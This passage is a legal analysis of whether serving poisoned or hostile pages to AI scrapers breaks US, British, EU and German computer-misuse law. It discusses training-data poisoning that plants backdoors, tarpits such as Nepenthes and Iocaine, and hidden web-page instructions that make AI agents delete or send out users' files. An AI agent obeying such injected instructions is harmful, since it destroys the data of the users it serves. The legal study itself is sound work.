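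An older case is closer to one in which the victim collects the harmful material. In *Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc*, Judge Heartfield (1999) recounts *North Texas Preventative Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), in which a software supplier in a dispute with a medical-imaging company sent it an ordinary-looking update disk. The disk contained a time bomb set to shut the software down on January 31, 1996, and the company loaded the disk onto its own computer. A federal court in California concluded that sending disabling code this way might count as a transmission if the sender intended harm. In *Shaw* itself, Heartfield read "transmission" more broadly, so that it could include selling laptops with faulty code in their floppy-disk controllers. The statute now excludes private suits over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware and software, so that claim would be harder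 to bring today, but the exclusion doesn't change the meaning of "transmission".

These cases make it difficult for an operator to rely only on the fact that the scraper fetched the pages itself. However, the supplier in *North Texas* targeted a particular customer and sent it the kind of disk it expected. An operator who leaves pages in a directory that robots.txt disallows is more like someone who leaves a disk on a park bench. A developer might reply that the operator's web server sends a new copy to everyone who requests one.

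The reply is much stronger if the operator serves the hostile pages only to visitors that look like AI scrapers. Software can check each request and send suspected scrapers pages that no human visitor receives. The operator has then chosen a type of recipient and set up a machine to send it harmful content, which seems to count at least as much as mailing a disk.

### Publication to an audience

A page that anyone can read raises a different problem, which came up in 2008 when the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued three MIT students under the damage provision. The students planned to give a talk at the hacker conference DEFCON about weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare system. According to the Digital Media Law Project, Judge Douglas Woodlock said at a weekend hearing that the talk would be a "transmission", and he temporarily barred the students from providing information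 that would help others bypass the system's security.

Ten days later a second judge disagreed. In the Digital Media Law Project's *Transcript of Oral Argument* (2008), Judge O'Toole concluded that publishing information to an audience is probably not "transmission" under the damage provision. He relied partly on the comma before the words "to a protected computer", which suggested to him that the transmission, as well as the damage, must be to a computer. He added that "information" appears in a list with technical words such as "program" and "code", and that the legislative history pointed mainly to viruses and worms. He declined to continue the ban but said this was "not a definitive resolution" of the statute's meaning, and the case settled before he could write an opinion.

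How far these remarks protect a published page depends on who receives the information. The students' talk was for people, who might or might not have gone on to forge tickets. Only computers receive white text on a white background or a page that a server reserves for scrapers, so on Judge O'Toole's reading these look more like transmissions than the talk did. His reasoning would be more useful to someone who published an error-filled article that both people and scrapers could read.

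Judges have another reason to be careful with the word "transmission". *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin* (Posner, 2006) concerned an employee who wiped his work laptop before returning it. Judge Posner acknowledged that pressing the delete key transmits a command to the computer, but wrote that treating all typing as transmission "might be stretching the statute too far", especially as the statute carries criminal penalties. A similar worry applies to websites, because if every answered request is a transmission, ordinary website operators cause millions of them.

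The employee in *Citrin* still lost on this point because he had also loaded a secure-erasure program that prevented the company from recovering its files, and loading it was a transmission. Posner saw no difference between downloading the program from the internet and copying it from a disk. His caution concerned everyday actions and did not extend to a program intended to do damage. For operators, this probably means that serving ordinary web pages won't count as a transmission, but serving something built to harm the machine that receives it might.

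### Is prose "information, code, or command"?

In everyday English any text is information, so all three versions of the 300 pages easily qualify. If Judge O'Toole was right that the word has a more technical meaning here, whether each version qualifies depends on its content. Albert and colleagues cite *United States v. Singla* (2023), in which a federal court in Georgia consulted dictionaries and arrived at the definition "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

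Version C fits that description well. An instruction to delete files makes a susceptible agent delete them, even though the instruction is in English. Khanna nevertheless considers it an open question whether the statute covers natural language in a web page, and no court has settled it. A judge might also read the statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment.

Version B is harder to fit into the *Singla* definition. Text that plants a backdoor contains no instructions for the training software, which would process a page of recipes in the same way. The effect comes from a pattern repeated across hundreds of documents, so no single page works as a command. The suggestion by Siva Kumar and colleagues in 2018 that poisoned examples are "code" seems strained when the examples are paragraphs of English. "Information" fits better, since the text is data the operator designed for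 a machine to process.

The words in version A are meaningless, but the links between its pages may not be. Crawlers follow links, so a tarpit that endlessly produces new ones does, in a sense, make a crawler do something, while a directory of 300 pages makes it do very little.

Every web page is written in HTML, which is code, so publishing any page might count as transmitting code. Even so, publishing an ordinary page such as a parish newsletter would not break the statute, because the offence also requires damage and an intention to cause it.

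### Did the developer authorize what its scraper fetched?

In the damage provision, "without authorization" modifies the damage, not the transmission. The question is therefore whether the developer agreed to have its systems impaired, which developers practically never do. A site operator could argue that the developer authorized whatever arrived by sending the scraper to collect pages, but that would at most authorize the transmission.

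The leading appeals decision on damage, *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (Cook, 2011), supports that reading. After Pulte, a house builder, dismissed a construction worker in September 2009, a labour union bombarded the company with thousands of phone calls and emails, partly through an auto-dialling service. Pulte's email system limited how many messages an inbox could hold, so staff could no longer access business emails or write to customers. Writing for the Sixth Circuit, Cook threw out Pulte's access claim because the union had used communications systems that were open to the public, and so had not accessed them without authorization. But she allowed the damage claim to go ahead because the union's right to contact the company did not include a right to clog its systems.

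By the same logic, requesting a page gives the server permission to respond, but not to cause damage through its response. The customer in *North Texas* also loaded the disk willingly, without knowing what was on it.

An operator who posted a clear warning would have a better argument. If the directory opened with a notice that its text would harm any AI model trained on it, and the developer copied everything anyway, the developer might have accepted the risk, although no court has held this in a reported decision. A robots.txt entry alone is weaker, because it marks pages as off limits to scrapers without giving a reason. However, a warning would also be good evidence that the operator knew what the pages could do, and it would help little in version C, where the agent's user asked for a summary and probably never saw the notice.

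### When is an AI system damaged?

The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. It doesn't define the three key words, so Judge Cook used dictionary definitions. "Impairment" means deterioration or an injurious weakening, "integrity" includes an uncorrupted condition and soundness, and "availability" is the capability of being used. She concluded that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the victim's ability to use its data or systems. She was deciding whether Pulte's allegations were sufficient, and the company had not yet proved them.

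Version A would fail this test, because a crawler that fetches 300 useless pages out of the billions it visits can carry on as before. Pulte's trouble came from the volume of messages, and a tarpit with endless pages might conceivably tie up a badly designed crawler in a similar way. Cook cited a Louisiana ruling that slow processing and error messages are impairments. But she also cited a Minnesota case in which a claim over unwanted text messages failed because the phone's owner hadn't alleged that the messages stopped her from making calls or sending texts.

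In version C the answer depends on what the agent does. Deleting a user's files is clearly damage. Leaking a conversation probably isn't, because, as Albert and colleagues explain, courts generally distinguish damage from a loss of confidentiality. The damage provision therefore fits an operator who destroys data, while stealing data would fall under the access provision, if either. A single wrong answer, such as a silly summary, may fall outside both. Siva Kumar and colleagues took this view in 2020 of inputs that trick a system into one mistaken result, since the system works as well afterwards as before.

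Training poisoning is the hardest case. If a developer updates an existing model with poisoned text and it gets worse, the text has weakened a sound system, as in *Pulte Homes*. But many large models start as random numbers and are trained on a huge collection of text that already contains the poisoned pages. Such a model never existed in a clean state, so it is unclear what has deteriorated.

The developer could answer that a model can lack "soundness" without ever having been in a better condition. On this argument, a court should compare the model with the one the developer would have had without the poisoned pages. The argument makes good sense, but the court would have to find "impairment" by comparison with a model that nobody ever built, and judges may hesitate to do that under a criminal statute.

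Another argument is that the damage was to the training data, which already existed when the scraper added the poisoned pages. Some courts have described damage as a reduction in the "completeness or usability" of data, and a collection with a hidden backdoor in it is less usable. The operator would point out that the other documents are intact and that the developer can delete the bad ones, which may be a tiny share of the whole.

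Developers commonly save copies of a model during training, and one of these might supply the missing "before". If the poisoned pages all came late in training, a copy saved just before them would lack the backdoor and the next copy would have it. In practice the pages are likely to be scattered through the data, so the last clean copy might have barely learned anything. Every later copy would be better than that one at almost everything, apart from the backdoor.

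The disk controllers in *Shaw v. Toshiba* were faulty when they left the factory, which makes the case look like a useful precedent for poisoned models, but the customers complained that the controllers corrupted their files, which is damage to something other than the faulty product. A poisoned model could also damage something other than itself. If a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments ran an attacker's program on a user's computer, the user would have a previously sound system that was now damaged. The user's claim wouldn't depend on whether the model had ever been clean, but the developer's would, which makes the developer's claim more difficult.

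Even then, not every flaw would count as damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked in 2018 at what point a machine-learning system becomes damaged, particularly one with an open-ended purpose. A general chatbot already gets many things wrong, and one more error about the radius of the Earth hardly impairs it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said the statute's terms "damage" and "loss" focus on "technological harms", and gave corrupted files as an example. A proven backdoor seems close enough to a corrupted file that a court would probably accept it as damage, at least once it had been triggered. A small drop in average quality, the kind Poison Fountain's makers hope for, would be much more doubtful.

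### Loss, the $5,000 threshold and the right to sue

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, and that could include the agent's user as well as the developer. The claimant can seek compensation and an injunction, which might order the operator to take the pages down. But the violation must involve one of five listed factors. Four concern medical care, physical injury, public health or safety, and US government computers. A developer would normally have to rely on the fifth, a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, and could then recover only economic damages. Damage to ten or more computers can raise the maximum prison sentence, but it isn't by itself grounds for a civil suit.

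"Loss" means the reasonable costs to a victim, including those of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems to their earlier condition, as well as revenue lost because of an interruption of service. The calculation below uses invented prices to show how this might work for a developer that finds a backdoor from version B.

| Item | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
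| Two engineers investigate for 40 hours each, at $100 an hour | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Finding the 300 pages and removing them from the dataset | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Further training on clean text to weaken the backdoor | $20,000 | $29,000 |
| *Or, instead of further training:* training the model again from the beginning | $5,000,000 | $5,009,000 |

A developer that has found a real backdoor should have little trouble meeting the $5,000 threshold, because the investigation alone costs more than that. The dispute would be about the last two rows. The operator would argue that full retraining was not a "reasonable" cost if further training would have solved the problem for $20,000. The operator could also question whether retraining restores the model to its earlier condition, since the model had never been free of the backdoor. And if the developer was going to replace the model in a few months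 anyway, much of the $5 million was not a cost of the offence.

In version A, an engineer might spend two hours adding the directory to a block list, at a cost of $200, and the claim would fail because that loss is below the threshold. In version C, suppose that five users each pay $1,200 to recover deleted files, for a total of $6,000. Prosecutors could reach the threshold by adding up losses from a related course of conduct across several computers. The statute reserves that rule for government proceedings, so the five users might not reach the threshold in a private suit.

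Courts look at the evidence for these figures. Judge O'Toole doubted that the MBTA could show $5,000 of loss, because its estimate depended on how many people would go on to forge tickets. Lance, by contrast, had spent $17,370 on memory cards to remove Sullivan's code, or about $21 for each disabled computer. Sullivan objected that nobody had proved when Lance spent the money, but the Fourth Circuit relied on testimony that the company had fixed everything within a few days, well inside the one-year period. A developer would have similar evidence if it kept records of its engineers' hours.

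A civil claimant must sue within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage. The second date matters for backdoors, which can go unnoticed for a long time. If a scraper collected the pages in January 2027 and the developer found the backdoor in March 2030, the developer could sue until March 2032. But the text does not mention discovering who caused the damage, so a developer could lose the right to sue if it knew about a backdoor for two years without working out which website it came from.

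## How do British and European computer-misuse laws treat it?

British law probably covers more of this conduct than the CFAA does. In England an operator can commit the main offence without intending or causing any damage. The offences that European Union (EU) countries share are narrower, and text that plants a backdoor seems to fall into a gap between two of them.

### The British offence

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to a person who does an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" and knows it is unauthorised. The person must also intend to impair, or be reckless about impairing, a computer, a program, access to programs or data, or the reliability of data. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Act only creates crimes, so unlike the CFAA it doesn't give a developer a right to sue.

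Section 3 helps a prosecutor in three ways. Temporary impairment is enough, the operator needn't have a particular computer or model in mind, and no impairment has to happen. If the operator served version B to a scraper in order to plant a backdoor, the offence could be complete even though the developer's filters discarded all 300 pages. Under the CFAA's damage provision, the same facts would amount to an attempt at most.

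The prosecutor's main difficulty is the phrase "in relation to a computer". An act is unauthorised if the person doing it isn't responsible for the computer and doesn't have consent from someone who is. Website operators are responsible for their own servers and can put what they like on them, so the prosecutor has to show that serving the pages was also an act in relation to somebody else's computer.

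Sending a page to a scraper seems to qualify as an act in relation to a computer, especially if the operator serves the page only to scrapers. It is less clear that the same act relates to a training cluster, the group of computers on which a developer trains a model, because the cluster may receive the text months later in a dataset that another organisation compiled. The prosecutor may not need to prove the link to the cluster. The act has to relate to "a computer", which could be the scraper's, while the intended impairment can affect programs or data on any computer.

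### Does a company consent to whatever its scraper collects?

An operator could argue in England, as in the US, that a developer consents to every page its scraper requests. The closest English authority is *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (High Court of Justice, 2006). After the insurer Domestic & General dismissed David Lennon, he used a mail-bombing program to send the company about half a million emails, most of them under the name of its human resources manager. A district judge threw out the section 3 charge, reasoning that the offence was meant for viruses and similar code, and that the company had set up its servers to receive email.

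The High Court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack accepted that the owner of an email server ordinarily consents to receiving email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up to the door. But he said the company hadn't consented to emails sent to disrupt its system, just as a householder doesn't consent to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". Jack suggested testing whether Lennon knew this by asking what answer he would have expected if he had requested permission first. The court decided only that there was a case to answer. Lennon later pleaded guilty, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

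The judges applied an older version of section 3, which prohibited "unauthorised modification" of a computer's contents. Parliament has since replaced that wording but kept nearly the same definition of "unauthorised", so their reasoning about consent probably still holds.

Jack's test works well for version B. No developer would agree if a site operator asked to give the developer's scraper 300 pages written to plant a backdoor, and the operator would know that. By sending a scraper to collect web pages, the developer probably doesn't consent to receiving those pages.

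Version A is harder because the two judges in *Lennon* emphasised different things. Lord Justice Keene distinguished emails that the recipient merely doesn't want from emails that overwhelm the server, and thought that a recipient who doesn't block the first kind might have consented to them. On that approach, the developer consents to 300 pages of nonsense but might not consent to an endless tarpit that ties up its crawler. Jack looked more at the sender's purpose, which counts against someone who serves nonsense purely to waste a scraper's time, because they aren't trying to communicate with anybody. Keene's distinction seems the better guide here because developers already expect to filter out worthless pages.

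The robots.txt file complicates the comparison with email. Lennon sent unwanted emails to somebody else's server, whereas the operator in the example leaves text on their own site, in a directory they have asked scrapers to avoid, and the developer's scraper collects it. If the operator had asked about putting poisoned text there, a developer that promises to honour robots.txt might have replied that its scraper would never see the text. An operator who honestly expected that answer wouldn't know that the act was unauthorised. However, version B can only work if a scraper ignores the file, so someone who wrote the pages to plant a backdoor can't easily claim to have expected every scraper to stay out.

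### Recklessness and unreliable data

Unlike the CFAA's damage provision, section 3 also covers recklessness, which broadly means unreasonably taking a risk that one knows about. This matters most to people who run a tarpit to protect a server. Someone who installs Nepenthes to get rid of crawlers, but realises that its random text may end up in a model, doesn't intend to harm the model but may be reckless about it. The operator must also know that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness about that isn't enough. A person who sincerely believes that scrapers take pages at their own risk may not have that knowledge.

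The word "reliability" could also make the British offence broader. Under the CFAA, it is hard to show damage to a model that was never clean, or to a dataset whose other documents are intact. This difficulty may matter less in England, because adding false material to a collection can make the collection less reliable even if its existing contents don't change.

*Zezev*, a 2002 case that Jack quoted in *Lennon*, gives some support for this. Mr Justice Wright said there that putting a bogus email into a computer's files, pretending that another user wrote it, impairs the reliability of the computer's data. Version B similarly adds text that isn't what it appears to be. But the email was false about its author, whereas a poisoned page may come openly from the operator's own website. If false content were enough, much of the web would make datasets less reliable, and the publishers' guilt would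 depend almost entirely on consent and their state of mind. Jack also thought that an email sent under a false name as a joke, without malice, might be within the recipient's implied consent. The same reasoning would probably protect Germain's hot-dog article.

Section 3 doesn't require actual impairment, so the weakness of version A isn't a complete defence. An operator who hoped that 300 pages of nonsense would ruin a chatbot had the necessary intention, even if the hope was unrealistic. Even wanting to slow the scraper down might count as intending to impair a program temporarily. The operator's better argument is that the developer consented to receiving junk.

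### Other British offences

The British offence of unauthorised access, in section 1, is also broader than its US counterpart. It covers causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised. "Access" includes copying, altering or erasing data, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone got past an access barrier. The offence fits version C well, since the hidden instructions are meant to make an agent delete or send out its user's files. A prosecutor might even argue that the operator in version B intended to alter the data that make up a model, although the developer's own software makes the change.

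Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an "article", which includes programs and data, believing that it is likely to be used for an offence under section 1 or 3. That creates a risk for a tarpit's developer and for a project like Poison Fountain, which supplies the poisoned text. An operator who obtains such material intending to use it for one of those offences commits a separate offence, even before publishing anything. The maximum sentence is two years.

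Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the worst cases. The 300 pages are very unlikely to qualify. However, the section is unusual in stating that the act need not be a direct cause of the damage, or the main one. If a backdoor disrupted health services, for instance, an operator couldn't escape liability simply because other people's decisions had contributed more.

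### The EU directive and the Budapest Convention

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* requires EU countries, apart from Denmark, to have certain offences in their own law, and they may go further. The directive does not itself make anyone criminally liable. Article 4, on interference with systems, covers seriously hindering or interrupting an information system's functioning by inputting, transmitting, damaging, deleting or altering data, among other methods. Article 5, on interference with data, covers deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data, or making it inaccessible.

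Both articles apply only to conduct that is intentional and "without right", meaning the owner or another right holder hasn't authorised it or national law doesn't permit it. Countries may exclude minor cases, such as those causing insignificant damage. Because the articles require intent, someone who runs a defensive tarpit and is merely reckless about harming a model is safer under these minimum rules than in Britain.

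The directive builds on the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, which countries began signing in 2001. The United Kingdom and the United States have also joined it. The convention contains the same two offences in reverse order, with data in Article 4 and systems in Article 5. A country may limit the data offence to conduct that results in serious harm.

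Neither offence fits Version B well. Serving the pages could count as inputting or transmitting data, as Article 4 of the directive requires, but a model that writes gibberish after a rare phrase still works for nearly everyone, so it is hard to say that the pages seriously hinder a system. Article 5 doesn't require serious disruption, but its list of acts omits inputting and transmitting. A prosecutor would have to argue that adding bad pages to a dataset "deteriorates" the data already there, or that the operator "alters" a model by supplying text that the developer then trains on.

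The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) summarises Article 5 more broadly, as unlawful interference that impairs the integrity or availability of data. A court might find that summary useful, but the article itself lists specific acts. Version A falls outside both articles, and countries could in any case treat it as minor.

National laws also differ, so the same 300 pages could be criminal in one EU country and lawful in another. In 2017, the Commission found that 13 countries' laws on data interference had no equivalent of "deteriorating", the word that best fits a poisoned dataset. Finland required an intention to cause harm or financial loss, and Latvia and Lithuania required major damage or substantial harm.

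### German computer sabotage

Section 303b of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) seems to fit poisoned pages closely. It covers anyone who interferes with data processing of substantial importance to another by "entering or transmitting data", intending to adversely affect another. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the processing is important to a business or public authority. An especially serious case, such as one causing major financial loss, can bring up to ten years.

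In version B the operator's server transmits the pages, and the operator intends them to harm the developer. The intended harm needn't be physical or financial, because the German word, *Nachteil*, means a disadvantage. Training a commercial model is clearly important to the company that does it. But the German text, which Hochschule Mittweida's *§ 303b Computersabotage* reproduces, also requires the person to disrupt the processing *erheblich*, or substantially, a word the official English translation omits. That is harder to show, because a training run that takes in 300 poisoned pages finishes normally, and an untriggered backdoor disrupts nothing. If the backdoor made a widely used agent wipe its users' files, the argument for substantial disruption would be much stronger.

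Germany also punishes attempts, and courts judge an attempt by what the offender imagined he was doing. An operator who served version B expecting it to cripple a company's chatbot might be guilty even if a filter removed every page. The same could be true of someone who expected version A to have that effect. But if the person failed, through gross ignorance, to realise that the attempt could never have worked, the court may reduce the penalty or impose none.

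Section 303a is simpler. It sets a maximum of two years in prison for anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, renders unusable or alters data. Version A does none of these things. Version B might alter a model's numbers, but only because the developer chose to train on the pages. Under the Code, a person can commit an offence "through another", so a prosecutor could portray the developer as the operator's unwitting instrument. That argument is ambitious when the developer is changing its own data. It is easier to make in version C, where an agent deletes a user's files against the user's wishes.

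Prosecutors can pursue most of these offences only if the victim requests it or they see a special public interest in prosecuting. A developer that would rather not discuss its scraping might not make that request.

There is little German commentary on this question. Slides for a May 2026 seminar by Schoettner, *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, list sections 303a and 303b as possibly relevant, with a note that there is "not much information" about the legality of data poisoning.

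### A website, scraper and training cluster in different countries

Each country decides whether its criminal law applies, and several can claim the same case. Under the British Act, section 3 applies if the operator was in the relevant part of the United Kingdom when acting, or if the act was "in relation to" a computer there. It also applies to UK nationals abroad if the act is a crime where they did it. The EU directive requires countries to cover offenders who act on their territory and attacks on systems there. German law treats an offence as taking place where the offender acted and also where a result that forms part of the offence occurred or was supposed to occur.

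The table applies these rules to an operator accused of serving version B. It assumes that the other elements of the offence are present.

| Operator | Scraper | Training cluster | Could England prosecute? | Could Germany prosecute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Frankfurt | Texas | Yes, the operator acted in England | Doubtful, since the intended disruption is in Texas |
| Ohio | Virginia | London | Only if serving the pages was an act "in relation to" the training computers | Probably not |
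| Berlin | Virginia | Texas | Only if the operator is a UK national and the act is also a crime in Germany | Yes, the operator acted in Germany |

If English courts read "in relation to a computer" broadly enough to include a training cluster in London, they also extend their reach to a website operator in Ohio who had no idea that the pages would end up there. Not knowing where the cluster was wouldn't disprove intention, because the operator needn't have had a particular computer in mind.

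Extraditing that operator to England could be difficult. Extradition generally requires both countries to treat the conduct as a serious enough crime. An American who was merely reckless about harming a model may have committed no equivalent offence at home, because the CFAA's reckless-damage offence requires unauthorised access.

### Reform in 2026

Britain is reconsidering its Computer Misuse Act, but mainly for the sake of security researchers. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026) records a minister saying in February that the government was still reviewing the Act. In May the government included reform of the Act in its planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign wants a statutory defence for good-faith work such as looking for vulnerabilities. At present researchers may have to rely on informal assurances. One told The Record that a senior police officer had said not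 to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

Such a defence might protect someone who publishes a hostile page to demonstrate a flaw, as Brave did with Tabstack, but it would be much less useful to an operator who wanted the page to do damage. In a paper on German law, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the country's computer science society, likewise considers sections 303a and 303b from the perspective of people who find security flaws.

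Some British lawyers treat poisoning as a matter of contract instead. Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises companies buying AI systems to ask suppliers for warranties about the integrity of their data and for rights to audit it, and does not mention the Computer Misuse Act. This approach may be more practical for a company that has a poisoned model, because the supplier is a known business that has signed a contract, while the person who wrote the pages may be anonymous and abroad.

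## What must the operator have intended?

To violate the CFAA's damage provision, the operator must have wanted to impair a computer or its data. Wanting to get rid of scrapers, or to make them expensive to run, isn't enough by itself. Under the main British offence, knowingly taking an unreasonable risk can be enough. An operator can be negligent without having thought about the risk at all. Operators can rarely deny publishing the pages, so a trial might be mostly about the operator's state of mind, and the operator's own public statements could be the best evidence.

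### Four states of mind

American lawyers often sort states of mind into the four levels of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that many states have borrowed from. New Jersey (2022), for example, has very similar definitions in its statutes. A single page of hidden instructions telling AI agents to delete their users' files (version C) can illustrate all four levels.

- Purpose means that the result is what the person is trying to bring about. The operator publishes the page because they want people who use the agent to lose their files.
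- Knowledge means being practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it. The operator only wants to embarrass the agent's developer, but has tested the agent and knows that it will delete the files.
- Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The operator puts the page up to test their own agent, realises that a stranger's agent might find it, and leaves it there anyway.
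- Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The operator copies the instructions from a security blog into a public page and never considers that agents might read them.

A higher level also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so someone who acts on purpose can't escape an offence of recklessness.

| Crime or tort | State of mind required |
|---|---|
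| CFAA damage provision | Knowingly causing a transmission, and intending damage |
| CFAA access provision | Intending to access a computer without authorization or beyond it |
| UK section 3 (impairment) | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and intending impairment or being reckless about it |
| UK section 1 (access) | Intending to secure access, and knowing that it is unauthorised |
| EU directive, Articles 4 and 5 | Intention |
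| German computer sabotage by transmitting data | Intending to disadvantage another |
| Trespass to chattels | Intending to interfere with the property, though not necessarily to harm it |
| Deception (the tort of deceit) | Knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about its truth, and intending someone to rely on it |
| Negligence | None, because the test is whether the person took reasonable care |
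| Product liability | Often none, if the product was defective |

The CFAA doesn't define "intentionally". In *Pulte Homes*, where a union flooded the email system of Pulte, a builder, Judge Cook relied on a dictionary and read the word to require a "conscious purpose" of causing damage, as the statute defines damage. The trial judge had dismissed the claim because Pulte never alleged that the union knew its messages would harm the computers. Cook thought this demanded too much, since a person can aim at a result without fully understanding how it will come about.

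Under her definition, an operator who only wanted to embarrass a developer could argue that being certain of the damage isn't the same as wanting it. That argument may not persuade a jury, because the operator planned to cause the embarrassment by getting the files deleted.

### Mixed aims

Most operators have more than one aim, and a lawful aim doesn't excuse an unlawful one. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, the union said it was only trying to organise Pulte's workers. The court allowed the claim to proceed because the union plausibly had slowing Pulte's computers as "at least one of its objectives".

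Keeping scrapers away from a site's real pages is the safest aim, because it can succeed without impairing anything. Protecting an artist's style, as Glaze does, is nearly as safe if the artist only wants to stop a model from learning the style, but riskier if the artist wants the model to learn something false.

An intent to raise a developer's costs is harder to classify. An operator who wants a developer to waste money downloading junk intends a financial loss, which isn't "damage" under the CFAA unless a computer or its data is also impaired. But an operator who wants the developer to pay for repairing a spoiled model also intends to spoil the model, just as someone who burns down a shop for the insurance money intends the fire.

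Wanting to punish a company is a motive, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the operator meant the punishment to include impairment. Cook treated the union's anger at Pulte as support for inferring that intent. Purpose is easy to show when operators want to damage AI in general, though they may have no particular victim in mind.

Protesters may also have a political motive. Stuff compares data poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. A judge might take a sincere political motive into account when sentencing, but that motive doesn't negate intent. The salt comparison is particularly unhelpful to a defendant because the workers spoiled the sugar deliberately.

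### Boasting as evidence

John Sullivan, the programmer whose logic bomb disabled his employer's hand-held computers, admitted planting the code but called it a harmless test. According to the Fourth Circuit, this left his state of mind as "the only real issue at trial".

Between leaving the company and confessing, Sullivan wrote three versions of a web page called "Dr. Crime". On it he complained about his former bosses and joked that he might have committed computer crimes but would never admit it. It ended "No regrets, no fear." A matching plaque hung above the computer that held the page and a copy of the bomb. An email from a friend indicated that he had put the page online.

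US evidence rules generally bar using someone's other acts to show bad character, but allow using them to prove intent. The trial judge therefore told the jury to consider the page only when deciding what Sullivan had intended, not whether he had planted the code. The appeals court approved. It found the page especially revealing because he wrote it when he could still have warned the company and prevented most of the harm.

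The page never mentioned the logic bomb, so a boast can help a prosecutor without being a confession. A poisoner who mocks AI companies online while the pages are still up is in a similar position, but those posts wouldn't prove that the pages had damaged anything.

Prosecutors can also prove intent when the defendant hasn't boasted about it. *United States v. Carlson* (Irenas, 2006) upheld the conviction of a Philadelphia Phillies fan who sent thousands of emails at a time, partly to complain about the baseball team's management. Allan Carlson admitted knowing that the emails would clog an inbox, but said he had expected this to last only a few minutes. The court held that the jury could infer his intent from his actions and his considerable technical skill. An operator with the skill to configure a tarpit may also find it hard to claim they didn't know what it does.

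### What the makers have said

The makers of poisoning tools have publicly explained their aims, sometimes very candidly. Their statements aren't automatically evidence against an operator who installs one of the tools. A prosecutor would have to connect the statements to the operator, for example by showing that the operator repeated them or chose a setting that the maker had described as harmful.

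The Nightshade team's statements are the most careful. According to MediaNama (2024), the team said its goal was "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies would pay for licences. A defendant would quote this to show that the aim was to get companies to buy licences. A prosecutor would reply that the images raise costs by damaging models, and would quote lead student author Shawn Shan, who told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that "it will damage your model if you take my data".

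Shan gave the defence a better argument in the same interview when he said that his side also wins if a company filters out the treated images, since the company then isn't training on the artists' work. Someone content for the poison never to reach a model doesn't seem to be aiming mainly for damage. But he also said that "some collateral damage" might be worth it. That sounds like an admission of recklessness, although he was answering a question about companies using Nightshade for their own ends, not about harm to innocent users.

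The maker of Nepenthes posted a notice in capital letters on his website calling the program "deliberately malicious code intended to cause harmful activity", according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. The site describes a defensive use, which hides a website's real pages among false addresses, and an offensive one for people who "just want to see these AI models burn". An operator's settings could therefore matter more than the notice. An operator would support a claim of defence by using only enough false pages to hide the real ones, and would undermine it by paying for extra bandwidth to feed crawlers as much text as possible.

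Gergely Nagy, who wrote Iocaine, said much that both sides could use in a January 2026 interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026). He said that when he sent crawlers error messages, some returned in disguise and in greater numbers. Iocaine's nonsense pages have a practical purpose because every link on them contains a unique marker. Any visitor that later requests such a link must have got it from those pages, so the software can identify the visitor as a crawler. An operator could explain the nonsense this way without mentioning AI training.

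Nagy also spoke of making crawler operators' lives "a living hell", and was encouraged by research suggesting that a few hundred pages could ruin a model. He then described sending some crawlers a short script that freezes Chrome-based browsers. He said it might have used up the whole computer's memory, which "would be beautiful", but he had no confirmation that it had. Such a script is a far simpler case for a prosecutor than poisoned text, because it is clearly code, a frozen browser is unavailable, and the freezing is intentional. The best reply is that the script stopped the crawling, as he said it largely did, but that is only a reason for freezing the browser, which would still be intentional.

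Poison Fountain's intent is the hardest to defend because its stated aim is to damage AI systems. It also asks visitors to its website to help "the war effort" by passing on the poisoned data. In atomic128's forum thread, one participant suggested that poisoning was more like copy protection, with good data for companies that pay and bad data for those that don't. Another replied that the site didn't read that way. An operator who joined for copy protection would need evidence of that motive, preferably from before any dispute began.

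### What a warning notice proves

A notice that a directory contains text harmful to AI models could help to prove recklessness in Britain, because it shows that the operator was aware of the risk. But it also suggests that the operator would have been happy for scrapers to stay away. This counts against a purpose of causing damage, so the notice may help an operator charged under the CFAA's damage provision.

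A scraper might never process a notice on the home page. A notice in tiny print or added after the scraper's visit would prove little about what the operator wanted at the time.

Secrecy is sensible for a trap, but it makes it harder to argue that the operator only wanted to keep scrapers out. Ars Technica reported that Nepenthes users were discouraged from revealing that they had installed it, which left crawler operators without warning.

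### Harm meant only for scrapers that ignore robots.txt

An operator might claim to have wanted to harm only scrapers that ignored the site's robots.txt file. Criminal lawyers call this conditional intent. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. For example, someone who plans to take a coat only if its owner agrees has no purpose to steal. *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* describes a burglar who does have a criminal purpose because he intends to steal unless there is no money in the house.

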